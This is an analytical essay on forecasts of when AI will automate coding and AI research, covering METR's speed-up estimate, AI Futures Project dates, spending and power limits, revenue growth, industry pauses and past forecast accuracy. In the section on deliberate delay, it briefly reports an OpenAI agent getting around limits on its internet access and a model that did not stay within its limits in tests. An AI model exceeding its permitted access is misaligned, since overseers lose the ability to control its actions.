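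Forecasters therefore argue about "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth trying. If models soon have better taste than the best researchers, fewer experiments may be wasted and progress could accelerate greatly. If they don't, faster coding will help less and less as the other work takes up more of the time. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two papers but chose poor evidence and couldn't recover, which fits the second possibility, though the model was older than the ones METR studied. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

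### From a faster pace to a date

The AI Futures Project's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), uses such evidence to estimate when an "automated coder" will exist. This is an AI so useful that a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast's simplest method estimates the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, called the uplift, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially.

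Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, estimated that the uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The date is sensitive to the inputs. Anthropic's staff surveys, after an adjustment for one unusually strong model, imply a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. An uplift of only 1.2, the upper figure from a METR study of programmers, would delay it to May 2029. METR thought its study underestimated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

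In November the group applied several methods to METR's new estimate. AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, or about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. Extending recent trends in research taste and automation put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027, while extending employees' own productivity estimates put it in mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027.

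Most of these methods depend on the same report about one company, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Selecting the few simulations that match an unexpected measurement works well if the model is right and progress was unusually fast, but it gives misleading dates if the measurement or the model is wrong.

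A calculation with invented error rates shows how much the first possibility matters. Suppose there was a 4% chance that the speed-up was really this large, and that METR would report such a figure half the time if it was and a tenth of the time if it wasn't. After the report, the chance that the speed-up is this large is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.096), or about 17%. The group had other evidence and good reason to think its 4% was too low, but a surprising and uncertain measurement should usually move a forecast only part of the way toward the measured result.

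Zvi agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecast dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why people needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

### Whether compute and power can keep growing

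The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. One reason to expect this is that recent progress has depended on rapidly growing spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. At that growth rate, they would spend about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of what the United States produces in a year. Spending growth has to slow well before then unless AI starts earning enormous amounts of money.

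Electricity supply is a related limit. The largest operational AI data centre in September 2026 used about 946 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A company can buy chips in months, but power stations and transmission lines often take years to build. If spending levelled off, the amount of computing available would keep growing as computing got cheaper, but more slowly.

Revenue from AI products pays for some of this growth. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He points out that combined growth can speed up even if each company grows at a constant rate. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic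 becomes a larger part of the total.

For example, suppose one company's revenue is 10 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another's is 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The test is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year now that it is large. Revenue is a useful check on benchmarks because customers pay for work they find valuable, though fashion and price competition also affect it.

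The AI Futures Project, whose forecast dates are among the earliest, thinks that training compute and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly, but that automated research will more than make up for it. METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and said it had little confidence in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

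Ord and the AI Futures Project could both be partly right. If AI becomes good enough at research before spending slows, better algorithms could replace extra computers. If spending slows first, AI will have fewer experiments to learn from, and full automation could take much longer.

### Technical difficulty and deliberate delay

In 2026, some companies stopped parts of their work because they worried about their models' behaviour. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September, OpenAI paused much of the remaining training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

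These pauses are not evidence that models had stopped improving. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so the delay lasted weeks or months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a month without progress would leave it 16% below the trend, too small a difference for METR's tests to detect.

But a delay can also be the result of technical difficulty. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in tests. Making a model do what people authorise is an unsolved technical problem, and a system that can't be trusted with an employee's access to files and accounts can't do all of that employee's job.

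Longer delays are possible. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. By early December Amodei had published a second essay with legislative proposals, according to Zvi's *AI #197*.

The forecasts differ in how they treat a possible slowdown. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown, and AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted. The Forecasting Research Institute's question doesn't state such an assumption, so its later dates may partly reflect expected regulation. If governments stopped the largest training runs in 2027 and AGI had not arrived by 2035, the delay would count against a forecast that allowed for government action but not against one that assumed no slowdown.

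A condition like this would also let a forecaster blame a missed date on any pause, however short. One way to prevent this is to compare forecasts with progress in the months when training continued normally, or with the compute that companies actually used.

### How recent forecasts have fared

The Institute's panel probably underestimated progress on METR's benchmark. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the best 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3.1 hours, so most of the growth the panel expected over eight months had already happened. METR has published no later figure that settles whether the forecasts were too low, but the horizon would have stayed near them only if progress had suddenly stopped.

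*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on the quantities they had predicted was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

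By November the same group said that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Their earlier grades could also be right, because those averaged many quantities, such as benchmark scores and revenue, while the November comparison used only the speed-up from AI. That speed-up matters most to their forecast but is one of the hardest quantities to measure.

Their forecasts have changed quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Changing a forecast after important news is reasonable, but a three-year change after one report also shows how uncertain the earlier date was.

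Other specialists were also surprised. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

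Recent forecasts have therefore erred in both directions. The large surveys and the Institute's panel have mostly underestimated progress, while the best-known detailed scenario overestimated it for the scenario's first year. None of these results directly tests a date for AGI, because a forecaster who correctly predicts next year's benchmark results can still misjudge how much progress AGI requires. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be easier to judge. It will have been too early if, by the end of 2027, no company is close to preferring AI researchers to human ones and there has been no long pause in development.
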